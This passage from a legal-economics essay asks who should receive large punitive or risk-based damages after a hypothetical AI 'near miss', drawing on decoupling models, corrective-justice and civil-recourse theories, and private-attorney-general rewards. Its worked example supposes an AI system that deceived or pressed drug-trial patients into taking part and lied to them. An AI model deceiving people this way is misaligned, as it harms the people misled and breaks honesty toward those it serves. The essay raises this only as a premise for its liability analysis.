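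One reply, from the economist Robert Cooter, is that courts can already reduce or bar recovery by plaintiffs who were careless about their own safety, under the defense of contributory negligence. That defense would work against someone who ignored an obvious warning. It would work much less well against a volunteer who merely asked fewer questions than usual, because a court would have trouble telling that person from someone the system had fooled.

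In a near miss, people who seek exposure to harm might even do some good by revealing a dangerous fault early. But a reward of 800 million dollars would also attract people who provoked trivial failures and presented them as signs of catastrophe, or who invented their injuries. Either kind of claim would make the charge a less accurate measure of the developer's risk.

Another argument comes from insurance. Money may do little to relieve pain, so people might not buy much insurance against it, even though they would pay a great deal to avoid it. Economists have concluded that an injurer should pay what avoiding the pain is worth to the victim, but that the victim should receive less. The risk component is an extreme case, since hardly anyone would buy a policy that paid $800 million for a $200,000 loss.

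### Polinsky and Che's model of decoupling

Decoupling means that the defendant pays a different sum from the one the plaintiff receives. Polinsky and Che (1991), in *Decoupling Liability*, show how decoupling could maintain deterrence with fewer lawsuits. If the plaintiff receives less than the defendant pays, the government keeps the difference, as already happened with punitive damages in states that had split-recovery statutes. If the plaintiff receives more, the government makes up the difference.

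Suppose 60 per cent of victims would sue for an award of 100, but only 30 per cent would sue for 50. Under ordinary liability, with both the payment and the award at 100, the injurer expects to pay 60 for each accident. If the injurer's payment rises to 200 and the plaintiff's award falls to 50, the injurer still expects to pay 60, because 30 per cent of 200 is 60. The injurer therefore takes the same care, and the number of accidents stays the same while the number of lawsuits halves.

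The victims do much worse. As a group, they receive 15 per accident instead of 60, and the government collects the other 45. Polinsky and Che do not count this as a cost to society, because it only moves money from the victims to the government.

The example leaves out the injurer's own legal costs, which the full model includes. An injurer chooses how much to spend on care so as to minimize

c + p(c) × F(x) × (y + b)

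- c is the cost of the care the injurer takes.
- p(c) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care increases.
- x is the plaintiff's award, and F(x) is the probability that a victim's legal costs are below x, so that suing is worthwhile.
- y is the injurer's payment, which cannot exceed some maximum, m.
- b is the injurer's cost of going to trial.

The injurer's care depends on x and y only through F(x) × (y + b), its expected cost after an accident. As long as y is below its maximum, the court can raise y and lower x so that this product does not change. The injurer then takes the same care and there are as many accidents as before, but fewer victims sue. This is always an improvement, so the injurer's payment should be as high as possible. If a trial costs the injurer 20 in the example above, its payment has to rise to 220 to keep its care unchanged when the number of suits halves,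 because its legal bills halve too.

Polinsky and Che compare this to the economist Gary Becker's argument that a government can save on policing by catching fewer offenders and fining each one more. They concede that governments hardly ever impose fines as severe as Becker's theory implies, and that similar criticism applies to their own theory. For instance, if injurers are risk-averse, a lower payment imposed more often may be better.

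Once the defendant's payment has reached its maximum, only the plaintiff's award can still be adjusted. For small harms, the award should be low, because preventing them is not worth many lawsuits. For very large harms in the model, the plaintiff should receive more than the defendant pays, with the government paying the difference, because more lawsuits are the only remaining way to increase care. Polinsky and Che warn that such a subsidy could tempt people to fabricate accidents.

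### Decoupling in a near miss

The basic model assumes strict liability, as Weil's scheme does, and Polinsky and Che think the same reasoning applies to negligence as courts apply it in practice. The model also assumes that an accident harms one person out of many potential victims, whose legal costs differ. A near miss may have only one possible plaintiff, but the mathematics still works if the developer cannot know that person's legal costs in advance. F(x) is then the probability that this person sues.

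In practice, though, the result is different when there is only one possible plaintiff. If a company causes thousands of accidents, cutting the share of victims who sue from 60 to 30 per cent still leaves hundreds of lawsuits. With one possible plaintiff, the same cut leaves a 70 per cent chance that nobody sues and the developer pays nothing. To keep the expected payment at 80 billion dollars, a court would have to charge about 267 billion when the plaintiff does sue. Few companies could pay that, and the reason for the near-miss charge is that the developer can pay only a limited amount. If 80 billion is already the most it can pay, the court cannot make up the difference by charging more, so a smaller award that discourages the lawsuit weakens deterrence.

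The award can fall a long way before it discourages anyone from suing. If no plausible lawsuit against the developer would cost more than 50 million dollars, a patient certain to win would sue for 60 million as readily as for 80 billion. Cutting the award from 80 billion to 60 million would neither reduce deterrence in the model nor save legal costs, because the same suit would go ahead. The case for the cut then rests on moral hazard and the other effects of paying someone a fortune for an injury. The same limit on legal costs also weakens the suggestion that the government should top up awards for very large harms, since extra money is useful only while it leads more people to sue.

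The model also assumes that each side's legal costs are fixed, regardless of the amount at stake. *Should Plaintiffs Win What Defendants Lose?* (Choi and Sanchirico 2002) drops this assumption and reaches a different result. It cites a study of American civil cases in which median lawyer hours were more than two and a half times as high when over 500,000 dollars was at stake. If a court raises the defendant's payment, the defendant fights harder, which makes each suit more expensive and may discourage plaintiffs from filing. If the court cuts the award, the plaintiff's side puts in less effort and is less likely to win.

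That loss of effort matters most when the defendant could lose a great deal. If a smaller award reduces the plaintiff's chance of winning by one percentage point, a defendant facing a 5-million-dollar judgment saves 50,000 dollars on average, while a developer facing an 80-billion-dollar judgment saves 800 million. If the developer's chance of losing is about 50 per cent, its payment would have to rise by about 1.6 billion dollars to restore the lost deterrence, which would give it even more reason to spend on its defense. Choi and Sanchirico conclude that the case for letting plaintiffs keep everything is strongest in high-stakes suits against rich companies before unpredictable juries, which fairly describes a near-miss case. They would discourage excess lawsuits with a filing fee, which does not reduce a plaintiff's effort once the case has begun.

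This is the best economic argument for a large award, but it probably does not justify $80 billion. It depends on the plaintiff's side using more money to produce more convincing evidence. A legal team with a few hundred million dollars may already have hired every useful expert, and another billion might add almost nothing. The argument does count against an award that barely covers the cost of suing, since the developer could then outspend the plaintiff many times over.

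The parties could also settle and leave the government with nothing. Suppose a court would charge the developer 80 billion dollars and give the injured patient 60 million. Any settlement between those sums leaves both better off than a trial. Polinsky and Che assume that the plaintiff makes a single demand, which the defendant must accept or reject. The patient could then demand about 80 billion and keep the whole windfall. If the developer makes the single offer instead, it could settle for about 60 million, and the charge would deter almost nothing. A court would have to approve the settlement, as courts already do in class actions, and collect the public's share.

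### What remains of the windfall objection

If it doesn't matter who gets paid, a court should not cancel the charge merely because the patients do not deserve the money. This is a good answer to critics who would rather let the developer pay nothing than let a patient collect 800 million dollars. But it works poorly against critics who would make the developer pay and send the money elsewhere, because someone who thinks the recipient doesn't matter has no reason to object to that.

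The economists' own concerns also give a positive reason to pay the plaintiff less. Under the numbered argument, the plaintiff could keep the risk component if there was some other good reason for it. Deterrence is such a reason for as much money as it takes to bring the suit and fight it properly, and moral hazard is a reason against paying more than that. So an economist who rejects corrective justice may still oppose most of the windfall.

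The view also depends on a dollar being equally valuable to everyone. Most economists would accept that an extra dollar does more good for a poor person than for a billionaire. If so, when one patient receives 80 billion dollars, most of the good the money could do is lost, even if the payment deters the developer perfectly. The complaint that everyone else in danger gets nothing has some force on these economic grounds, though it concerns how the money is used and not who has a right to it.

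### Whether punitive damages deter anyone

All of this assumes that companies respond to the prospect of punitive damages. The economist Kip Viscusi tested this in *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (1998) by comparing the states that allow such awards with four that generally do not: Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Washington. He reasoned that if punitive damages made companies more careful, these four states should have worse safety records.

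Between 1988 and 1992, the states without punitive damages had 10.1 toxic chemical accidents per 100,000 people, compared with about 13.5 in the rest of the country. Accidents that injured or killed someone were also less common in those states. The share of industrial facilities that reduced their toxic discharges was 36 per cent in both groups. Adjusting for differences such as income and industry mix did not reveal a deterrent effect from punitive damages either. Viscusi concluded that the law should abolish punitive damages against companies in safety and environmental cases, and leave deterrence to markets and regulators.

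The legal scholar Theodore Eisenberg replied that the sample was too small to detect a deterrent effect. He and the statistician Martin Wells also argued that Viscusi had misunderstood the states' rules on punitive damages. The small sample is a serious weakness because punitive damages are rare. Sharkey cites federal figures showing that in 1996 plaintiffs received them in only 4.5 per cent of the civil trials they won in the country's largest counties. A company might sensibly respond to so small a chance with changes too slight to show up in a comparison with four states. Viscusi's results are therefore good evidence against a large effect on chemical safety but weak evidence against a modest one.

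Both sides of the wider debate were connected to the litigation over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Viscusi disclosed that a grant from Exxon had helped pay for his research. Calandrillo (2012) disclosed that he had contributed to a Supreme Court brief making an economic case for punitive damages against Exxon.

Viscusi argued that juries set punitive damages so unpredictably that companies cannot reduce them by being careful. This explanation for his results matters more to the near-miss charge than the chemical accidents do. A legislature could make the charge more predictable by announcing a formula in advance, but a jury would still have to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Weil tolerates large errors in individual cases, which is reasonable if safer developers still pay less on average. But if juries chose figures unrelated to what developers did, developers could avoid the charge only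 by not releasing their systems. The charge would give them no reason to make those systems safer, even if the average award were exactly right.

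## The view that punitive damages belong to the person wronged

Some legal scholars deny that punitive damages are a windfall. They argue that a wronged person has a right to take them from the wrongdoer, whereas economists treat the award as a price on dangerous conduct. These scholars therefore reject the first step of the argument from corrective justice, that plaintiffs may recover only damages that repair the wrong.

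This view is most attractive in a case like *Haryanto v. Saeed* (Texas Court of Appeals, 1993). Soerono Haryanto, a wealthy hotel guest, pointed a gun at Mohammed Saeed, a hotel employee, and made him kneel and kiss his feet. He mocked Saeed as a servant and held him for nearly an hour while demanding $1 million from the hotel. A jury awarded Saeed $1 million in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages. Encarnacion (2022), in *Resilience, Retribution, and Punitive Damages*, remarks that paying the $2 million to Saeed seems perfectly appropriate, yet Haryanto would lose just as much, and other people would probably be deterred just as much, if the state took it. A defender of the award therefore has to explain why it should go to Saeed.

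### Punishment for a private wrong

Colby (2008), in *Clearing the Smoke from Philip Morris v. Williams*, bases this view on an old distinction between public and private wrongs. An assault wrongs both the victim, who suffers pain and humiliation, and the community, whose members all feel less safe. A prosecutor punishes the public wrong, while the victim punishes the private one by winning punitive damages. A public wrong can also occur without a private one. For example, a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has committed a crime but no tort.

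In medieval England a victim had to choose between seeking money through a writ of trespass and seeking vengeance through an "appeal of felony", a prosecution that the victim brought personally. An appeal could end in the wrongdoer's execution but paid the victim nothing. Between the thirteenth and sixteenth centuries the Crown gradually took over prosecution and used it to keep the public peace. According to Colby, this left vengeful victims without a lawful remedy until punitive damages gave them one. An English judge remarked in 1814 that letting juries punish insults helped prevent duels.

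American courts relied on the same distinction in the nineteenth century, when defendants who had already faced criminal punishment complained that punitive damages punished them twice for one offense. The courts answered that the criminal penalty was for the wrong to the public and the damages were for the wrong to the individual. Colby thinks this is still the only good explanation of how a civil court can punish anyone without the safeguards of a criminal trial, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt. On this view, Saeed is entitled to the money because Haryanto humiliated him and nobody else. *Beyond the Multiple Punishment Problem* (Colby 2003) had already argued that paying the plaintiff makes no sense if the punishment is for a wrong to society.

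The history is more mixed than this suggests, as Colby admits. In 1836 Pennsylvania's highest court described punitive damages as a way to correct offenses against public morals, and it did not adopt the private explanation until 1878. Sebok (2007), in *Punitive Damages: From Myth to Theory*, counts at least six functions that courts of the period gave to punitive damages. The old cases show that judges could think of the punishment as belonging to the victim, but not that they had to.

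Many readers will also dislike the idea of a court helping anyone take revenge. Colby replies that revenge is dangerous when it has no limits, and that a court can hear the accused first and make the punishment fit the offense. He doubts that criminal trials alone are enough to satisfy victims. Prosecutors often leave rich and well-connected people alone, and research by Kenworthey Bilz suggests that victims are least willing to leave revenge to the state when the crime was an attack on their honor.

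### The right to answer an insult

John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky developed civil recourse theory, which holds that because the state forbids people to enforce their rights by force, it owes anyone who has suffered a wrong a lawful way to act against the wrongdoer. In *Civil Recourse, Not Corrective Justice*, Zipursky contrasts this idea with the theory that tort law exists to make wrongdoers repair the losses they cause. Under civil recourse theory, the victim's power to act against the wrongdoer can go beyond repair. Zipursky argues elsewhere that the victim has a "right to be punitive" when the wrong was malicious or reckless.

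Sebok explains where such a right might come from. Courts at first allowed punitive damages only for torts that insulted or humiliated the victim. They later extended them to wrongs that showed a similar lack of respect, such as fraud or a company's decision to put profit ahead of protecting its customers from a known danger. He argues that such a defendant violates two rights. The first is the ordinary right to bodily safety or property, and compensation remedies that violation. The second is the right to be treated as a person whose safety and property others must respect. Haryanto could have paid all of Saeed's medical bills and lost wages without remedying the second violation.

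Marc Galanter and David Luban reached a similar position in "Poetic Justice" (1993), drawing on the philosopher Jean Hampton. Hampton held that a person who deliberately wrongs another falsely claims to be worth more than the victim. Galanter and Luban argue that punishment refutes that claim by inflicting an "expressive defeat," in which the wrongdoer has to submit to the person he looked down on. A court that ordered only compensation would treat Haryanto like a guest who had carelessly knocked Saeed down the stairs.

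These arguments give victims a good claim to control the punishment, including the power to forgive or settle. They are less successful at explaining why victims should get the money. If Saeed sued and won, but Haryanto had to pay the 2 million dollars to the Texas treasury, Saeed would still have defeated him in public. Encarnacion points out that revenge has the same problem, because it aims to make the wrongdoer suffer, and the wrongdoer suffers equally whoever gets the money. His article tries to explain why it should go to the victim.

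### Encarnacion's argument from resilience

Encarnacion starts from the idea that people often respond to a disaster by trying to come back better than before, not just to recover. He calls this resilience, but only when the people affected help bring it about. If a charity builds a better house for a man who lost his in a hurricane, the man is better off but has not been resilient unless he played some part in the work.

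Coming back stronger is especially valuable after a malicious wrong. The wrongdoer has treated the victim as weak or worthless, and victims can come to believe it. A victim who ends up better off can instead see the attack as having failed, and even helped. Encarnacion's main example is Frederick Douglass, who fought the "slave breaker" Edward Covey, won, and described the fight as a turning point that revived his determination to be free. But the benefit depended on luck, since Douglass might have lost or been punished afterwards. Encarnacion imagines that Douglass had instead taken enough of Covey's money to pay for his escape and a new life. Covey's loss would then have been Douglass's gain, without luck being needed to turn one into the other.

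Punitive damages work the same way. Haryanto's punishment is the payment that makes Saeed richer than he was before the attack, so sending it to the treasury would defeat half its purpose. Encarnacion also argues that if someone has to pay for Saeed to end up better off than before, no one would be a fairer choice than Haryanto.

This gives Saeed a claim that the treasury lacks, because only he has a humiliation to overcome. But the argument from fairness shows only who should pay for the improvement if anyone must. It doesn't show that victims are entitled to end up better off at another person's expense, or how much better off they should be. Encarnacion limits the award to an amount in proportion to the gravity of the wrong, and he concedes that this does not solve the jury's practical problem of choosing a figure. In a case like Saeed's, where the wrong was vicious and the award was twice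 the compensation, the account seems at least as plausible as the claim that he received money he had no right to.

### Markel's punishment on behalf of the public

Dan Markel, a criminal law scholar, agreed that civil courts should punish but thought they should do it for the public. *Retributive Damages* (Markel 2009) proposes that private plaintiffs seek, on the state's behalf, what is in effect a civil fine. The court would set the fine mainly as a percentage of the defendant's wealth, with a higher percentage for worse conduct, and would add any profit from the misconduct that compensation had not already removed. Defendants would have more protection than in an ordinary civil case but less than in a criminal one. The fine would count towards any later criminal penalty for the same conduct.

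Most of the money would go to the state. The plaintiff would receive legal fees and "a modest and fixed award" for bringing the misconduct to the public's attention. Because the award is a reward for that service, it would not depend on the size of the fine, and the plaintiff would have no more claim to the fine itself than a witness would.

Colby objects that a government could escape the constitutional protections for criminal defendants by handing its prosecutions to private citizens. But the two men disagree less about what the plaintiff should receive than their theories suggest. Markel separates the public fine from two other payments, one to make defendants bear the full cost of what they do and one to vindicate the victim, so he could let Saeed keep a sum for his humiliation. Colby agrees that a victim should not collect punitive damages for what the defendant did to everyone else.

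### What these theories leave out of a near miss

If a plaintiff may punish as well as seek repair, the first step of the corrective-justice argument is wrong as it stands. A small change fixes it, so that a plaintiff has a right to damages only so far as they repair *or punish* a wrong that the defendant did to that plaintiff. Colby, Sebok and Encarnacion could all accept this version. The rest of the argument is unchanged, and it still follows that the plaintiff has no right to the risk component.

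Colby cites an 1857 stagecoach case, *Wardrobe v. California Stage Co.*, that comes close to the near-miss charge. The trial judge had told the jury it could set damages high enough to make an example of the company and discourage reckless driving that put passengers in great peril. California's Supreme Court reversed the judgment. It accepted that the plaintiff could recover more than compensation, but not as "a public prosecutor, to vindicate the wrongs of the community". In 2002, a California jury awarded one smoker $28 billion in punitive damages on top of $850,000 in compensation. Colby thinks no rational system could impose such a penalty for harming one person, however badly the defendant had behaved. The lone patient in the worked example would collect almost three times as much.

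On Colby's view, danger to others matters only as evidence of how the defendant treated the plaintiff. If a manufacturer knows that its televisions have started several house fires and sells another one anyway, the earlier fires show how little it cared about the new buyer. A jury may punish the manufacturer more severely for that indifference, but may not add a sum for each of the other houses. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Philip Morris v. Williams*.

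He also lets a victim seek enough to stop the defendant from wronging that victim again. Total damages multiplied by the chance of having to pay them should then exceed the profit the defendant expects from wronging the plaintiff. Suppose a developer gained 50,000 dollars by deceiving one patient and had a one-in-five chance of being held liable. Total damages would need to exceed 250,000 dollars, which is only 50,000 more than the patient's compensation.

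Encarnacion reaches the same limit by dividing punitive damages into two kinds. Retributive damages punish the defendant for ill will towards the victim, and they belong to the victim. Deterrence damages discourage future misconduct, and he accepts that these are windfalls, which a split-recovery statute or another device may send elsewhere. He would have juries enter each kind on a separate line and forbid them to consider deterrence, or the need to encourage lawsuits, when setting the retributive amount. Weil's formula doesn't measure ill will, so all of its $80 billion would go on the deterrence line.

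A patient might answer that retributive damages must be in proportion to the gravity of the wrong, and that few wrongs are graver than putting the human race at risk. This answer treats everything the developer did as a single wrong that the patient has the right to punish. Some scholars hold a rival theory to Encarnacion's, that punitive damages compensate for harm to the community, and he replies that the community's representative should then collect them. By the same reasoning, the community's representative should collect damages that punish an offense against everyone.

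All of this assumes that the developer deserves punishment. Weil would also make careful developers pay punitive damages, and the patients have no claim to those. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked." A developer that tested its system thoroughly and honestly believed it was safe has shown no contempt for anyone, so punitive damages would not answer an insult or defeat a false claim of superiority.

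Colby does allow for a no-fault charge. He argues that a state may make defendants bear the full cost of their activities without criminal safeguards, provided that it does not mean to punish them, and he recommends that such a state drop both the word "punitive" and the requirement of a guilty state of mind. Weil's scheme fits this description well. But Colby defends the charge because it serves the public, not because it vindicates a plaintiff's right. On his account, a careful but unlucky developer may owe the 80 billion dollars, but it does not owe the money to the patients as victims.

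### Patients as unwitting test subjects

The patients have a better reply, which does not depend on the danger to other people. They agreed to help test a drug, or the AI system tricked or pressed them into agreeing. Nobody asked whether they would also help test an AI system that might be dangerous, but they ended up doing so, since their injuries revealed the fault. Hampton's wrongdoer treats the victim as something to use for his own purposes, and a company that lets people discover by getting hurt whether its product is safe is a clear case of this.

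On this reply, the patients differ from everyone else because the developer used them to find something out. It put a farmer in Peru at risk of extinction too, but did not use the farmer in this way. The reply also gives a reason to think 200,000 dollars for side effects might be too little, since the sum would be the same if the patients had known all about the system and volunteered.

The argument's force depends heavily on what the developer knew. If engineers had seen the system deceive people in earlier tests and released it to learn how often it would do so, what the developer did to the patients' bodies was close to fraud. If the developer suspected a problem and chose not to look, the patients still have a serious complaint. But if it had good reason to think the system was honest, it made a mistake and did not experiment on anyone. It makes little difference that the system itself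 lied, because punitive damages are a response to contempt, and that contempt has to be the developer's. In the worked example, the developer had also sold the system to a drug company, which chose the patients, so a court would need to ask which of the two companies was using them.

Suppose the developer knew about the danger. Its scale then matters somewhat to the insult, because a company willing to risk everyone's life for profit places little value on any one patient's. But the insult does not grow with the number of people at risk. Suppose the developer had confined the same system so that the most it could do was kill the hundred patients, again with a probability of one in a million. It deceives them in the same way, for the same reasons, and each faces the same chance of death. Valuing that risk as Weil does gives 1,000 dollars in total, or ten dollars for each patient. Without the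 confinement, each patient's share rises to 800 million dollars, though almost nothing about the developer's treatment of the patients has changed. Colby suggests that a victim whom the defendant singled out may have suffered the worse insult, in which case endangering everybody could make the wrong to each patient slightly less personal.

The insult also does not depend on how many patients the system injures. If only one patient had been injured, the developer would not have shown that patient a hundred times as much contempt. A deceived patient who had no side effects was just as much a test subject as one who did.

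No theory sets an exact amount for being used in this way, but *Haryanto v. Saeed* offers a rough comparison. Saeed was held at gunpoint for an hour and received punitive damages of twice his compensation. The same multiple would give each patient 400,000 dollars on top of the 200,000 for side effects. A jury might reasonably award more against a developer that knew of the danger. Encarnacion would let it consider the defendant's wealth, since a very rich defendant would hardly notice a small award and the victim would not seem to have won anything. Ten times compensation, or 2 million dollars for each patient, would be severe but defensible. Beyond perhaps 20 million, a hundred times compensation, it becomes hard to connect the award with what the developer did to that particular person.

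| Punitive award to each patient | Multiple of compensation | Total for 100 patients | Share of the $80 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 2 | $40 million | 0.05% |
| $2 million | 10 | $200 million | 0.25% |
| $20 million | 100 | $2 billion | 2.5% |
| $800 million | 4,000 | $80 billion | 100% |

Even on the most generous of these figures, the patients would need some other reason to collect the remaining 78 billion dollars.

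## The view that the plaintiff earns a reward for enforcing the law

A court cannot make the developer pay damages until somebody sues, and suing a large company is slow, expensive and uncertain. Some judges and scholars defend large punitive awards as payment for acting as a "private attorney general", a private person who sues partly to enforce the law for the public.

This defense relies on the exception in the corrective-justice argument for a plaintiff who has some other good reason to receive the money. The reward would still be a windfall in the strict sense, because the developer does not owe the money for anything it did to the patient. But Lord Reid objected to an "undeserved" windfall, and people can deserve pay for useful work.

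American injury lawyers usually work for a contingency fee: nothing if the client loses, and 33 to 40 per cent of the money if the client wins. Each patient in the worked example lost 200,000 dollars, so a third is about 67,000. That might pay for a simple lawsuit over the side effects, but not for proving that the release carried a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, which would take AI experts, access to the developer's internal records and probably years of argument. Suppose this costs 20 million dollars. Even if all hundred patients sued together and were certain to win, a third of their compensation would be less than 7 million.

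A patient who wanted only compensation would also have no reason to prove the larger risk, because the claim for side effects does not depend on it. The reward therefore has to pay the patient for proving that risk, which is the part of the case that matters to everyone else.

### From coal prices to bedbugs

The phrase "private attorney general" comes from Jerome Frank, a federal appeals judge in New York. Frank (1943), in *Associated Industries v. Ickes*, considered a challenge by an association of New York companies to federal orders that raised the minimum price of coal by 20 cents a ton. The government argued that coal consumers could never contest such orders in court, whatever the cost to them, because a public official, who had not sued, already represented them. Frank answered that Congress could authorize anybody to sue an official who exceeded his powers, even if only to vindicate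 the public interest, and he called such people "private Attorney Generals".

The companies in Frank's case sued without a reward because they wanted cheaper coal. The reward view supports a large award only when the plaintiff's own stake is too small to cover the cost of the case.

Congress had already given some plaintiffs an extra incentive to sue in the Sherman Act of 1890, which let victims of illegal monopolies recover three times their losses. But treble damages do little for someone with a small loss and a difficult case. Tripling a patient's loss would yield 600,000 dollars, far short of 20 million.

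Another method is fee-shifting, which makes a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's lawyers. In *Newman v. Piggie Park Enterprises* (1968), Black customers sued a South Carolina barbecue chain that discriminated against them. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 let them win a court order but no damages. The Supreme Court described a plaintiff who wins such an order as a private attorney general, and held that the defendant should ordinarily pay the plaintiff's legal fees. In 1975 the Court ruled that federal judges could not shift fees on this ground unless a statute allowed it, and a year later Congress passed one for civil rights cases. Fee-shifting pays for the lawsuit without making the plaintiff rich, so anyone who defends a windfall as a reward has to explain why fee-shifting would not be enough.

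Posner called payment to the plaintiff "a detail" in 1972, but he later gave a practical reason for it as a federal appeals judge. In *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging, Inc.*, Posner (2003) upheld an award to a brother and sister bitten by bedbugs in a Chicago motel. An exterminator had found the bugs in 1998 and offered to spray every room for $500, but the motel refused. By 2000 guests were demanding refunds, and the motel had told its desk clerks to call the bugs "ticks". It gave the brother and sister a room listed in its own records as not to be rented until treated, on a night when it filled 190 of its 191 rooms.

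The jury gave each plaintiff 5,000 dollars in compensation and 186,000 in punitive damages, a ratio of 37.2 to 1. Posner noticed that the total for each plaintiff was exactly 1,000 dollars per room in the motel, and doubted that this was a coincidence. He upheld the award anyway, reasoning that some arbitrariness was inevitable without guidelines for punitive damages.

The motel had argued for a limit of $20,000 in punitive damages for each guest. Posner replied that the whole case would then have been worth only $50,000, and the plaintiffs might have struggled to find a lawyer, especially against a company with a net worth of $1.6 billion that fought every point. A one-third fee would have been less than $17,000 under the motel's limit but about $127,000 under the jury's award. The larger sum seems a reasonable fee for a federal trial and an appeal, so the award was probably close to what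 was needed for the case to be brought. Posner also had other reasons for upholding the award, including that the harm was hard to value and that the motel may have profited by concealing the infestation.

Posner added that the usual reasons for punitive damages "fade" after billion-dollar oil spills and other huge economic injuries. Compensation alone can make those cases worth bringing. It is less clear how his reasoning applies to a near miss, because the plaintiff's injury is modest but the case is expensive. A punitive award of 37.2 times the patient's loss would be 7.44 million dollars, and a third of that would not pay for a 20-million-dollar lawsuit. His reasoning could therefore support a much higher ratio than he approved, but no higher than needed to get the suit brought and fought properly.

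Sharkey (2004), in *Governor Schwarzenegger Pumps Up Tort Reform*, accepts that punitive damages can persuade lawyers to take cases with modest stakes. She suggests that the plaintiff and the lawyer might deserve part of an award for bringing a suit in the public interest, but asks why the plaintiff should get all of a multimillion-dollar award. Answering her question requires estimating what bringing the suit is worth.

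### What statutes pay for the same work

The federal False Claims Act lets people who know about fraud against the government sue on its behalf. In these qui tam suits, the person who sues is called the relator. A defendant who loses pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each violation. The relator can receive up to 30 per cent of the proceeds, as the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit explains in an opinion reproduced in Law.co's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026). The share depends on how much the relator contributed, and is normally 15 to 25 per cent if the government took over the case and 25 to 30 per cent if the relator carried on alone and bore more of the cost and risk.

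A relator does not have to be a victim, because the reward is for information and effort. This weakens the patients' claim to a reward, since they may know little more than that a drug made them ill. An engineer at the developer probably knows the most about the risk of catastrophe. If the reward is for exposing that danger, the engineer may have a better claim to it than any patient.

California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA) requires the person suing to be a victim. An employee can sue an employer, on behalf of themselves and other workers, for civil penalties that the state's labor agency could have imposed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2288 (Kalra)* (2024) quotes the sponsor of the latest reform on why the state needs this help. According to the sponsor, nearly 600,000 California workers were losing almost $2 billion a year to wage violations, and the state's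 own wage claim process recovered only $40 million of that.

Until 2024 the agency kept 75 per cent of the penalties and employees received 25. Employer groups then backed a ballot initiative to repeal the act. The legislature quickly passed a compromise between business and labor to get the initiative withdrawn, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts PAGA Reform; November Repeal Initiative To Come Off Ballot* (2024). The amended act, in the California Labor Code's *The Labor Code Private Attorneys General Act of 2004* (2024), gives the agency 65 per cent and employees 35. In most cases the worker who sues must now have personally suffered every violation in the lawsuit.

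The standard penalty is 100 dollars for each affected employee in each pay period. An employer that broke a rule for 200 workers over 26 pay periods would owe 520,000 dollars. The agency would receive 338,000 and the workers 182,000, or 910 dollars each if they shared it equally. The act reserves nothing extra for the worker who sued, but it makes the employer pay that worker's reasonable legal fees. So the worker gains little personally from enforcing the law, and the lawyers' fees are the main incentive to bring cases.

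Neither statute's percentages would suit the near-miss charge. Thirty per cent of an 80 billion dollar charge is 24 billion, and 35 per cent is 28 billion. A fixed percentage is a reasonable way to pay for enforcement when the cost of a case rises roughly in proportion to the award, as it may for ordinary frauds and unpaid wages. But proving a risk to 8 billion people does not cost 8 billion times as much as proving a risk to one.

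### The price of one patient's lawsuit

A lawyer who collects only after winning breaks even, on average, with a fee of

F = C / p

where C is the cost of the lawsuit and p is its chance of success. If a patient's lawsuit costs 20 million dollars and has a one-in-five chance, F is 100 million. A lawyer who brought five such suits would expect to spend 100 million dollars and win once.

That 100 million dollars is 12.5 per cent of the patient's 800-million-dollar award. If the court pays the lawyer first, it can send most of the other 700 million elsewhere and the case will still be profitable to bring.

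The result is different if the court pays the patient and the patient pays the lawyer a third. For the lawyer to receive 100 million dollars, the patient must receive 300 million, which is 37.5 per cent of the award. The patient then keeps 200 million dollars, a thousand times the loss from the side effects. Almost none of that money is needed to prompt the lawsuit. The patient gets it only because the lawyer's fee is a percentage of what the patient receives.

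The patient deserves something for giving up time and privacy and enduring a long dispute. If a patient would want 100,000 dollars for this and the chance of success is one in five, the reward would have to be 500,000 dollars. The lawyer's fee of 100 million dollars brings the total to 100.5 million, of which the lawyer receives more than 99 per cent.

A real law firm would want more than these break-even figures, because it might wait years for its money and would recover nothing in four cases out of five. Choi and Sanchirico's argument about high stakes also implies that the developer would spend heavily on its defense, which would raise the plaintiff's costs and lower the chance of winning. The next table gives the fee under some less favorable assumptions.

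| Cost of the lawsuit | Chance of winning | Break-even fee | Share of one $800 million award | Share of the full $80 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 1 in 5 | $100 million | 12.5% | 0.125% |
| $50 million | 1 in 5 | $250 million | 31.25% | 0.31% |
| $50 million | 1 in 10 | $500 million | 62.5% | 0.625% |
| $200 million | 1 in 10 | $2 billion | 250% | 2.5% |

In the last row, one patient's whole award would not pay for the case. The patients would have to sue together, and the fee would then be a small part of the $80 billion. Suing together makes sense anyway, because the risk of catastrophe should only need to be proved once. Huang, in *Surprisingly Punitive Damages*, describes a similar problem with statutes that set a high minimum payment for each claim to encourage lawsuits. When thousands of claims arrive at once, the defendant pays for the same encouragement thousands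 of times. He suggests separating the part of an award that should grow with the number of claims from a fixed part that courts should award only once. The reward for exposing a near miss belongs in the fixed part.

The formula for the fee does not include the size of the catastrophe. If experts put the risk of extinction at one in ten million, the total charge would fall to 8 billion dollars and each patient's award to 80 million, but the case might be just as expensive to prove. In that case the lawyer would still need 100 million dollars, more than the whole award. Paying patients the risk component is therefore a poor way to pay for enforcement, since it offers some of them far too much and might offer others too little.

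Ordinary fee-shifting would not solve the problem either. If the developer had to pay the lawyer's 20-million-dollar bill after losing, the lawyer would recover only 4 million on average. A court would have to multiply the bill by five to make up the difference. In *City of Burlington v. Dague* (1992), the Supreme Court refused to allow such increases under the usual federal fee-shifting statutes, partly because they would encourage lawyers to bring weak claims. Dividing by the chance of success does create this problem. A case may be unlikely to succeed because the law is new and the defendant is rich, or because the claim is bad, and only the first kind of case justifies the larger fee. A legislature could fix the multiplier in advance and lower it once a few plaintiffs had won.

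### Enforcers whom nobody appointed

A private attorney general uses public power without having to answer to the public. In the United States, this complaint has become a constitutional challenge to qui tam suits.

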